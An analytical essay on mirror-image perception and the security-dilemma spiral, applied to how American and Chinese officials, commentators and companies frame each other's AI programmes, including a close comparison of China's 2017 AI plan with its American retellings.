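# Mirror-image perceptions in American and Chinese framings of the AI race

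## What mirror-image perception means, and the AI rivalry it is applied to

Mirror-image perception is a pattern in which each of two rivals believes that it is defending itself and that the other is the aggressor. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described it in 1961, after talking with people in the Soviet Union. The pattern may now shape how Americans and Chinese think about each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI), which people in both countries often call a race.

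In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The goal, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council justified this goal largely by pressure from outside. Developed countries were already building national strategies around AI, and China trailed them in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Seven years later, the leading recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The commissioners also cited pressure from abroad. They wrote of China's "goal of displacing the United States as the leading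 global power", and one of them, Jacob Helberg, stressed how fast China was moving towards AGI, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

So each body told its home audience that the country had to catch up or stay safe, and each proposed to do it by coming first. Both were fairly open about this ambition. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, presented the 2017 plan as a step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. The American commissioners wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership". The State Council, however, runs a government and can order ministries to act, while Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted that the commission advises Congress. Its 12 members were unanimous, but their recommendations were not binding.

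### Bronfenbrenner's conversations

Russian was Bronfenbrenner's first language, so he could have conversations with Soviet citizens that most Americans could not. He was born in Moscow and spoke no English when he arrived in the United States in 1923, and his parents went on speaking Russian at home, as he told Elder (1998) in *Oral History Interview*. He was a child development specialist at Cornell University and went to the Soviet Union to study children's peer groups. His visits began in 1960, according to Time magazine. His fluency also made his hosts suspicious, and for the first year people kept asking him where he was born, although they knew.

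Outside his official appointments, he talked to strangers in parks, shops and restaurants and on public transport. He was disturbed by how familiar their opinions sounded. In his 1961 paper, *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*, he compared what he had heard with what Americans commonly believed about the Soviet Union, and found the same five beliefs on both sides.

| Belief about the other side | American version | Soviet version |
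|---|---|---|
| They are the aggressors | Moscow wants to impose its system on the world, as Czechoslovakia, Berlin and Hungary show | Washington wants to impose its power on the world, as its ring of bases and its interventions in Korea and Lebanon show |
| Their government exploits and deceives the people | A small group of Communists controls the press and holds elections with one party | A clique of capitalists and militarists controls the press and offers voters two parties with the same interests |
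| Their people do not really support the regime | Soviet citizens would prefer the American system if they had the choice | Americans would prefer the Soviet system if they knew the truth about it |
| They do not keep their word | They say they have stopped nuclear tests and probably continue them underground | They demand inspections in the name of disarmament and want them for spying |
| Their policy verges on madness | Their demands over Berlin and disarmament are unrealistic and could bring war | Their demands over Germany, China and disarmament are unrealistic and could bring war |

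Some of these beliefs were better founded than others. Soviet ballots did list only one candidate, and American U-2 aircraft had flown over Soviet territory to photograph it. Bronfenbrenner's point was that the two sets of beliefs mirrored each other. He thought this was partly because people first judge a group as good or bad and then assign it whatever traits fit, and they do this more readily when they feel threatened.

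Bronfenbrenner (1963) also found the habit in children. In *Young Trees*, he described showing photographs of Russia to a class of American fifth and sixth graders. Several pictures showed roads lined with young trees, and a child asked why the trees were there. One classmate suggested they stopped people from seeing what went on beyond the road. Another thought planting them made work for prisoners. When he asked why some American roads have trees, the children said the trees gave shade and kept the dust down.

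Bronfenbrenner's report of his travels is limited evidence. Soviet citizens in 1960 had good reasons to repeat the official line to a foreigner, and he had no survey to check his impressions against. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested the American half of the pattern more carefully. He listed friendly and hostile acts that both governments had carried out, such as placing rocket bases near the other country's borders, and gave students one of two versions of the list, identical except for the name of the country. The students judged the acts much less favourably when the list named the Soviet Union, according to *Enemy Images*, a teaching manual from the American association Psychologists for Social Responsibility. This is solid evidence of a double standard among American students, but it does not show what Soviet citizens thought.

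### The pattern in AI, and the terms for describing it

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the AI version in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao argues that Americans increasingly treat China's AI development as a systemic challenge, while Chinese observers widely regard the American-led framework of rules and technology alliances as a means of containing China. These images include the aggression and bad faith in Bronfenbrenner's table but leave out its beliefs about deluded citizens and mad policies. The essay is not neutral, since it traces in some detail how American officials came to treat AI as a security matter but offers no matching history of Chinese policy.

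Xiao borrows the concept of a "security dilemma", a term the political theorist John Herz introduced in 1950. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, and so provoke a response. Xiao applies the concept to states that stop cooperating out of fear, but the standard case is an arms build-up. For example, one government might buy a large stock of advanced chips because it fears falling behind. Its rival sees the purchase but cannot tell that fear motivated it, so it buys more chips too, and both governments end up spending a great deal without feeling safer.

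Whether that story fits depends on what kind of state each country is. A security seeker is a state that arms only because it is afraid. A greedy state wants gains, such as territory or dominance over its neighbours, even when it is safe. The two can be hard to tell apart because both might buy the same chips and give the same explanation for them. A greedy state has good reason to describe itself as frightened. A real government can also have both motives, fearing its rival and wanting gains that have little to do with that fear.

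Much of the evidence about the AI rivalry consists of official texts, which makes framing important. Framing is the use of words and comparisons to tell an audience what kind of situation it is in. The phrase "Manhattan Project", for example, brings to mind a secret military programme to build a decisive weapon in wartime. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of American society, whereas they considered the Manhattan Project too narrow. They still agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital to the country's economy and security, so the new comparison changed the tone of the proposal more than its goal. Xiao similarly observes that the word "race" in American official documents recast a general-purpose technology as a contest over national power.

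Definitions of AGI can also affect how alarmed a rival becomes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching human abilities and surpassing the best minds are very different thresholds. A system that equals a competent accountant or programmer would change an economy, but one that outthinks every living scientist and general could plausibly upset the balance of power between states. A rival who expects the more powerful system will be far more alarmed.

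Public texts are also only indirect evidence of perception. Officials write plans to win budgets, reassure investors and gain ministries' support, and they may say "we are behind" without believing it. Private conversation can get closer to what people think, which is one reason to study dialogues as well as documents. Diplomats call talks between governments "Track I" and unofficial talks between experts and former officials "Track II". Track II participants can speculate openly because what they say doesn't commit their governments.

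### Mirror imaging is a different problem

Intelligence analysts use a similar-sounding term, mirror imaging, for the error of assuming that the other side thinks like one's own. A well-known case is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised the US government. The Bharatiya Janata Party had promised during its election campaign to make India a nuclear power. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that American analysts had discounted the promise because they expected the new government to behave as they would have.

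The terminology is not settled. Psychologists for Social Responsibility use "mirror imaging" to mean Bronfenbrenner's mirror-image perception, in which each side takes protective steps that the other regards as aggressive. This pattern makes a rival look more different from oneself than it may be, because each side believes that it arms from fear and its rival arms from ambition. In its other sense, mirror imaging means seeing a rival as more similar to oneself than it may be. An American makes this mistake by concluding that Beijing must be racing for AGI simply because American companies are.

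The distinction matters in practice because a person who tries to correct for mirror-image perception can fall into mirror imaging instead. The belief that "they are only as frightened as we are" may be accurate or may be a projection. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, worried about projection in 1982, as American diplomats prepared for the START talks on strategic nuclear weapons. Its paper *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* blamed abrupt swings in American policy on basic misperceptions of how the Soviet leadership normally behaved, and urged the negotiators to learn what kind of state they were dealing with.

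### What the claim of symmetry asserts

Calling the American and Chinese images of AI symmetrical means only that each side describes its own programme as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance. One view may still be more accurate than the other, and the truth need not lie midway between them. *Elements of Conflict*, a Macmillan psychology textbook, makes this point about mirror-image perceptions in general.

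Each state's image contains a belief about itself and a belief about its rival. If both states are security seekers, each is right about itself and wrong about the other. If both are greedy, each is wrong about itself and right about the other. If only one is greedy, the security seeker is right on both counts and the greedy state is wrong on both, or is lying. The images match in all three cases, so showing that they match does not establish which case describes the United States and China. The right policy differs a good deal between the cases. Reassurance makes sense between two security seekers, but a greedy state may simply accept the concessions and give nothing in return.

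The claim also does not imply that the two states are morally alike. The glossary definition in Macmillan can blur this point, because in it each side sees itself as ethical and peaceful and the other as evil and aggressive. The narrower question for AI is who is defending and who is attacking. A person can hold that American and Chinese officials describe their AI programmes in nearly the same terms and that one of the two governments treats its citizens or its neighbours far worse. Bronfenbrenner's own case shows that both can be true, since the matching images of 1960 belonged to a democracy and a one-party state.

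### Main documents and events, 2016 to 2026

Two of the lesser-known Chinese plans are available in English. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, and DigiChina published a *Translation* of the industry ministry's plan for 2018 to 2020.

- **May 2016:** Chinese ministries issue a three-year "Internet+" AI plan.
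- **October 2016:** The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **20 July 2017:** China's State Council releases the 2017 plan.
- **December 2017:** China's industry ministry issues its AI plan for 2018 to 2020.
- **March 2021:** Congress receives the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*.
- **7 October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
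- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold government talks on AI in Geneva.
- **19 November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposes a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
- **26 July 2025:** China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.
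- **2026:** Donald Trump and Xi Jinping hold a summit.

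## How two states that feel threatened come to see each other as aggressors

Two governments that want only to be safe can each become convinced that the other wants to dominate it. Political scientists call this a spiral, because each government's precautions give the other a reason to take more. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) drew on diplomatic history and laboratory psychology to propose fourteen hypotheses about how it works. He had the Cold War and the two world wars in mind. Most of his account applies to AI, though AI brings some difficulties of its own.

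### The steps of the spiral

Government A, in the earlier example, buys advanced chips because it fears falling behind. Its leaders were in the meetings where they made that decision, so they know they acted from fear. They are not hiding this motive, and according to Jervis's twelfth hypothesis, people who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that those intentions are clear to others. A's rival, B, was not in the meetings, so it sees only the chips and orders its own.

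A's leaders now have to explain B's chip order. They believe that A threatens nobody and that B must know this, so they conclude that B is acting out of ambition rather than fear. So A buys more chips, and this time its leaders think they have evidence of B's ambitions.

Jervis's eleventh hypothesis covers this last inference. When another state does what we want, we tend to credit our own influence, but when it does something we dislike, we tend to look for the cause inside that state. A's leaders therefore leave out their own purchase when they explain the other state's behavior. Jervis quotes the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who thought a person gripped by fear of a rival "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear".

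Jervis also thought that leaders see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some officials regard suspicion as their job and partly because assuming the worst feels safer. They also see a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is, because outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining behind it. A research grant, a start-up's product launch and a general's speech can then look like parts of one plan, though the real process may be much messier. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), cites Matt Sheehan's finding that China's AI regulations grew out of a back-and-forth among people inside and outside the party-state, rather than simply coming down from the leadership.

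The Korean War is a clear example. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, recalls that as American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile. Indian leaders understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, they considered the attack unprovoked and decided that future cooperation was impossible.

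The same blind spot can affect planning. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions. He reasoned that it would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive and would lose only money if they were not. He left out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union would feel threatened and arm in response.

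A few officials can see their own country as foreigners might see it. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe wrote a memorandum on the German threat. Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, replied that to a foreigner reading the British press, the Empire must look like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach "without eliciting a scream". Jervis adds that few other Englishmen could believe anyone saw them that way.

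Jervis was also one of the spiral theory's sharper critics. In 1968 he complained that its supporters assumed the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and offered little evidence for this. Twenty years later he compared the spiral with what he called the World War II model, in which the danger comes from an aggressor that underestimates its opponents' will to fight. He also warned that growing hostility does not prove that either side has misunderstood the other. For example, the United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats through the 1930s because Japan would not give up dominating China and the United States would not accept it.

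Two states may come into conflict even when each fully understands the other's fear. Japanese leaders wanted control of Asian raw materials partly to feel secure in a future war with the West, and Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, doubts that sympathy for this position would have prevented the fighting. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a spiral in which a state knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Explaining American fears to Beijing, or Chinese fears to Washington, would do little to stop such a spiral.

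### One launch, two conclusions

In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German warships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. Jervis used the case to illustrate his last hypothesis, that people overlook how well their evidence fits other theories.

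A large national AI programme is ambiguous in the same way, because either a greedy state or a security seeker might launch one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the observer's conclusion depends on what they think a frightened state would do. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Say that an American observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that China is greedy and 0.7 that it is a security seeker. She thinks a greedy state would launch a large AI programme with probability 0.95. She also grants that a frightened state would probably launch one, and puts that probability at 0.8. China then launches a programme, and she works out the new probability that it is greedy:

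(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

Her opinion has barely moved. A colleague starts from the same 0.3 but believes that China has nothing to fear from the United States. He thinks a security seeker in China's position would launch such a programme with a probability of only 0.2:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

He now thinks China is probably greedy. Both observers saw the same launch and calculated correctly. If China then expands the programme and each observer applies the same probabilities to the expansion, the gap between their estimates widens.

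| Observer's view of the rival | Chance that a frightened rival would launch | Belief in greed before | After the launch | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has reason to fear us | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| It has nothing to fear from us | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

An observer in Beijing can make the same calculation about an American AI programme. If he starts with a 0.3 probability that the United States is an aggressor, and believes that it has nothing to fear from China because of its lead in chips and its many allies, he also arrives at 0.67. Suppose that both countries are in fact security seekers and launched their programmes out of fear. Each observer's own country is then an example of a frightened state launching a large AI programme, but neither observer uses it when judging the other country. Both therefore underestimate how likely a security seeker is to launch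 such a programme, and overestimate the chance that the other country is an aggressor.

That number can matter as much as general goodwill. Suppose an observer starts out far more trusting, with only a 0.1 probability that the rival is greedy, but thinks the rival has nothing to fear. After one launch, that probability rises to about 0.35, close to the 0.34 reached by the warier observer who allowed for the rival's fear.

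The suspicious observer may still be right. If the rival has nothing to fear, 0.2 may be the right figure and 0.67 a sound conclusion. An observer can't determine which figure is right from Bayes' rule alone and needs other evidence, ideally about acts that a greedy state and a frightened one would perform at very different rates.

A lower probability of greed may not change policy much either. Jervis pointed out that leaders have to weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. An observer who puts the probability of greed at 0.34 should still favour arming if being caught unprepared by a greedy rival would be more than about twice as bad as a needless race. At 0.67, arming makes sense even if being caught unprepared would be only half as bad. People who expect AI to decide the balance of power usually think that falling behind would be catastrophic, so they might keep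 racing even if they accept that the rival is afraid.

### Identical acts and a double standard

Psychologists can measure people's tendency to deny a rival the excuses they would give themselves. Stuart Oskamp did so in the early 1960s with his matched lists of American and Soviet acts, and later studies give a better idea of when this double standard is strongest and who shares it.

*A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes* (Oskamp and Hartry, 1968) asked 320 college freshmen about 50 actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently taken. The students almost always rated the American actions favourably and usually rated the identical Soviet ones unfavourably. This double standard was most extreme for warlike and competitive acts, fairly small for conciliatory ones and almost absent for the free exchange of information. If the pattern holds for AI,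 Americans would judge a Chinese stockpile of chips much more harshly than an American one but would be roughly even-handed about openly published research. Describing AI as a race would then add to the double standard by itself, because it presents ordinary research and investment as competitive acts.

*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (Eagles and Tobin, 1992) compared French-Canadian students with Americans. The French-Canadians also showed a double standard towards American and Soviet actions, although a weaker one. They were citizens of neither superpower, so national pride can't be the whole explanation. Ideas about which side is "ours", or which government deserves trust, probably matter too.

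Rating identical acts differently may not be bias. Jervis thought it quite logical for a person who believes that the Russians are aggressive to be suspicious of what they do, and a rocket base may well be more dangerous in the hands of one government than another. But some of the students' opinions seem to have depended on hearing only one side. When Oskamp and Hartry presented both sides, attitudes became more neutral, and opinions of American warlike acts in particular became less favourable. Researchers have since tried comparable exercises on Americans and Chinese.

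Suspicion can also extend to friendly acts. *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism* describes a survey experiment on why Americans remain sceptical of China's growing contributions to United Nations bodies. When the researchers drew attention to China's authoritarian government, participants tended to see its involvement as a strategic effort to undermine the liberal international order. Participants who reacted this way would presumably be just as wary of a Chinese proposal for an international AI organisation. The experiment does not show that such wariness would be mistaken, since a state can join an institution to weaken it.

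### What AI adds

Military AI is harder to identify than a Cold War missile was, because the same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to pick out targets. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military uses "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, a greedy state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state has trouble proving that its work is civilian.

Kot argues that earlier writers paid too much attention to the technology itself. Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips without alarming Washington nearly as much as China's progress has. He therefore also considers how closely a country's civilian and military industries work together and how far the state can direct private firms. If a government can order a firm to hand over its technology, a foreign observer has reason to treat that technology as potentially military, whatever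 the firm intends.

He then traces American export policy. In 2007 the US Commerce Department still tried to distinguish between Chinese buyers. It generally approved sales of controlled goods to civilian users and refused sales that would directly strengthen the military. It kept suspect organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American exporters need special permission to supply. According to Kot's count, the number of Chinese entities listed for military end use rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. The October 2022 restrictions went beyond individual buyers and covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for the whole country. American officials described this as a limited measure against China's military, but it affected civilian companies so much that a Chinese observer could reasonably see it as an attack on the country's economy.

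China has similar grounds for suspicion. Kot cites Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on Chinese defence industry, who found that American public and private institutions are more deeply entangled in defence innovation than Chinese ones. Since the late 1990s, Chinese planners have seen the American system as both a threat and a model to copy. American AI companies that once refused military work are increasingly willing to do it. The two systems are less alike in political control. Chinese firms depend more on state finance and often have party organisations or state shareholders, so the American worry that Beijing could compel a company to cooperate is better founded than the same Chinese worry about Washington.

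Kot's evidence has limits. He acknowledges that he studied a single case, and the Entity List records decisions made in Washington, not the number of Chinese military suppliers. Washington also used Huawei's 2019 listing, for example, as leverage in trade talks. Causation may also be reversed, with officials who already fear China finding military connections in more companies.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a critic who stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but not the model that engineers are training inside the building. A government with no secret military model therefore cannot easily prove that it has none. Hatz also cites AI governance researchers Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that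 secrecy can badly damage the trust that cooperation needs.

Many people also believe that whoever reaches the most powerful AI first will gain a lasting advantage. If being second looks disastrous, a frightened state is almost as likely to launch a programme as a greedy one. With both probabilities at 0.95 in the Bayesian example, the observer's belief that the rival is greedy stays at 0.3. The observer learns nothing about the rival's motives from the launch, but now has a stronger reason to launch a programme too, because waiting to learn more could mean losing. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

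The first-mover advantage may be smaller than governments assume. Kot cites Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy adds more to national power in the long run than having the most advanced version. If Ding is right, a country could be second to build a powerful model and still gain more from it. But believing in a large first-mover advantage is enough to start a spiral, because governments act on that belief long before anyone can check it.

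### Power can make a rival look more dangerous

Survey experiments in the United States and China suggest that feeling powerful can make people more fearful. A large lead in AI might therefore not reassure the public in the country that holds it.

In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months away from its first nuclear bomb. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour's nuclear programme. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of success. Participants whose country was more powerful saw the neighbour as more threatening, by an estimated 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among those who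 already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

A version of the experiment with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 added a third group, whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, participants leading the powerful country agreed more strongly that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment, by 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to see the situation as urgent. The researcher attributes these differences to intuitive thinking, arguing that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs.

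Support for attacking the neighbour's nuclear sites rose by much more, 1.21 points out of 10. This is weaker evidence about perceived threat, because the powerful group had also read that an attack would very probably work, and people can favour an attack they expect to work without feeling more threatened. The effects on perceived threat were small, and the scenario involved an imaginary country and nuclear weapons, not AI.

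Studies of real elites also link power to perceived threat. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, words for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. Neither finding proves that power caused the alarm. Officials often discuss their own strength because they are assessing a threat, and a more powerful state may provoke more real opposition.

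Still, these results give reason to doubt that a lead in AI would end the spiral. A country that pulls ahead frightens its rival, and its own leaders may not feel much safer. Both countries could even feel powerful at once, if American officials focus on their chips and leading models while Chinese officials focus on their factories and rapid progress.

### How the most alarming lines travel

Most officials and voters in each country rely on summaries, news reports and quotations of the other's AI policies rather than reading them in full, and these are not a random sample. Jervis noted that threatening acts tend to be dramatic, while cooperative ones can look as if nothing is happening. American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's agreement to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, under which the occupying powers withdrew their troops.

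Quotation has the same bias. An American can quote the Chinese State Council's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and omit its admission that China still trailed developed countries. A Chinese writer can quote the call for an American Manhattan Project and omit that it came from an advisory commission. Both quotations would be accurate, but alarming sentences are easy to find in a large country, whatever its government wants. If each of 200 commentators in a peaceful state had a 2% chance of writing something bellicose about AI in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98%. Finding such a line is therefore almost no evidence of greed, but a reader who sees it alone, under a headline, may think it reveals the government's real plan.

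Translation also affects how threatening a policy sounds. American officials have commonly rendered Deng Xiaoping's foreign-policy maxim *taoguang yanghui* as hiding one's capabilities and biding one's time, which sounds like preparation for a surprise attack. Chinese diplomats say it means keeping a low profile. A similar problem arises in AI policy with *junmin ronghe*, China's policy of linking its civilian and military industries. English-language writers usually call it "military-civil fusion", but Kot uses the blander "civil-military integration" for the general practice, including the American version. A reader who sees only the two English terms could easily think that China's policy has no American counterpart.

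News coverage can then repeat the alarming version for years. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study on Stanford's website, analysed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often stressed threats to the United States, while CNN more often stressed threats to other countries and international institutions. China's conduct also changed during that decade, so the trend alone does not show that the coverage was exaggerated.

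Some people also profit from alarm. Kot cites Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter, who argue that technology entrepreneurs hoping to sell AI to armed forces largely drive the competition, though he considers the evidence anecdotal so far. But Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) describes officials and companies in Washington that wanted to sell technology to China competing with those who wanted tighter controls. Large technology companies still lobby against limits on chip sales, and they have good reason to describe China as less dangerous than the hawks do. Chinese politics is harder to observe from outside, but Kot cites research tracing the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for exporting digital technology, partly to struggles among domestic interests. A foreign government that sees such a programme as a single national strategy may be reacting to the commercial aims of Chinese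 companies.

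## How Americans read Chinese AI plans, and how China explains them

Americans who warn about China's AI ambitions often say that China intends to overtake the United States by 2030. The date comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, which set its most ambitious goal for 2030. But the plan did not phrase that goal as overtaking the United States, and Americans have made it sound more ambitious as they have repeated it.

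### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In DigiChina's translation, the State Council expected Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. It expected "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025 and Chinese AI as a whole to lead by 2030, when China would be the world's "primary AI innovation center". It also wanted the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan (about $148 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) in 2030.

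Much of the plan is about running China. It calls for smart farms, better traffic control, computerised courts and care systems for an ageing population. It also calls for AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help keep society stable, which almost certainly means surveillance.

The plan has military as well as civilian aims. One of its six main tasks is military-civil fusion, which DigiChina's translators call "military-civilian integration". In the single paragraph on this task, the State Council called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. It also wanted new technology to reach the armed forces quickly and military technology to flow to civilian users.

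The State Council presented its AI plan partly as a response to "major developed countries", which it did not name, and called China's own security situation "more complex". But it aimed to do more than catch up. The plan's opening paragraph states the aim of building a "first-mover advantage", and the goals for 2030 include occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

The phrase that Americans quote most is hard to translate. The day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters that China would become the world's *zhuyao* AI innovation centre (State Council Information Office briefing transcript, 2017). *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so this could be the world's main centre or one of several major ones. DigiChina's translators wrote "primary" in this phrase but "major" for the same word in "major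 developed countries". Axios (2017) used "premier". In the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2017) wrote "an AI innovation center" in *Push for AI to strengthen global links*. The milder translation is possible, but the same list of goals includes "commanding heights", so Americans had good reason to think that China wanted to lead.

### What Americans made of the plan

Within a day, American accounts of China's plan began to differ from its text. Cadell and Jourdan (2017) reported for Reuters, in *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance*, that China planned to be a world leader by 2025. The State Council had expected only some Chinese technologies to lead by then, and its target for world leadership was 2030. Axios filed its story under the words "china declares ai war with us", but it also reported that the Obama administration had published its own AI paper nine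 months before.

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, summarized the plan at a conference in Washington. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported his summary, which readers can easily compare with the plan itself.

| By | The State Council, in DigiChina's translation | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" | "they will have caught up" |
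| 2025 | "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | "world-leading levels" and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | "they will dominate the industries" |

Schmidt's first line is fair, but his second turned a lead in some areas into general superiority, and his third turned leading into dominating. He then presented his paraphrase as an official Chinese statement, telling the audience "The government said that", according to Military.com's report *Google Exec* (2017). The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Google* went further and attributed the plan to dominate AI to China's military.

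Schmidt himself disliked the phrase "arms race". He wanted Washington to spend more on basic research, which President Trump's budget would have cut by $4.3 billion, and to admit more foreign scientists. The Chinese timetable gave him an argument for both. A month later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). The paper also said China had announced that it would lead the world by 2025, and called for a surge of American funding like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

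Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's 2021 report, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's hope of taking the lead in AI from the United States "within a decade". They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories. Their description of China's aim was closer to the text of China's plan than Schmidt's speech had been, since China was behind the United States and would have to pass it to lead.

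They also called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values individual liberty. This part of the American case does not depend on a translation. The State Council had written openly about using AI for social stability, and the police in Xinjiang, where the authorities have persecuted the Uighur minority, were using facial recognition and large databases. This conduct is good evidence of how Chinese leaders might use a lead in AI, but weaker evidence of whether they want one in order to dominate the United States.

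The intelligence agencies used stronger language in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), judging that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. StratNews Global and Defense One (2026) both highlighted this judgement. American analysts normally use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%. A year later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, told a House committee that Beijing "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030", according to New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026). The agencies may have secret evidence of such a strategy, but the 2017 plan would not be enough by itself, because two countries can both have world-leading AI and the State Council set no goal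 for where the United States should end up.

### OpenAI's warning

In March 2025 OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House that American companies were approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". He cited no source for this. He also asked the government to override state AI laws, protect the right to train models on copyrighted material, help build data centres and use more AI itself. All of these would help OpenAI's business, whatever China intended. By October OpenAI (2025) was using the 2030 deadline to argue for more electricity, pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51.

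Lehane also linked the 2030 goal to AGI, mentioning both in the same sentence, but Li Meng had told reporters in 2017 that experts did not expect AI close to human intelligence until about 2050. Li described the technology in the plan as AI built on big data, with some ideas from brain science. China's leaders may have become more interested in AGI since then, but the 2017 plan isn't evidence of that.

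Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Lehane's line as an example of companies using the race to argue against regulation. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping safety rules would probably be brief. This is an objection to Lehane's remedy, and it leaves open whether Lehane was right about the Communist Party.

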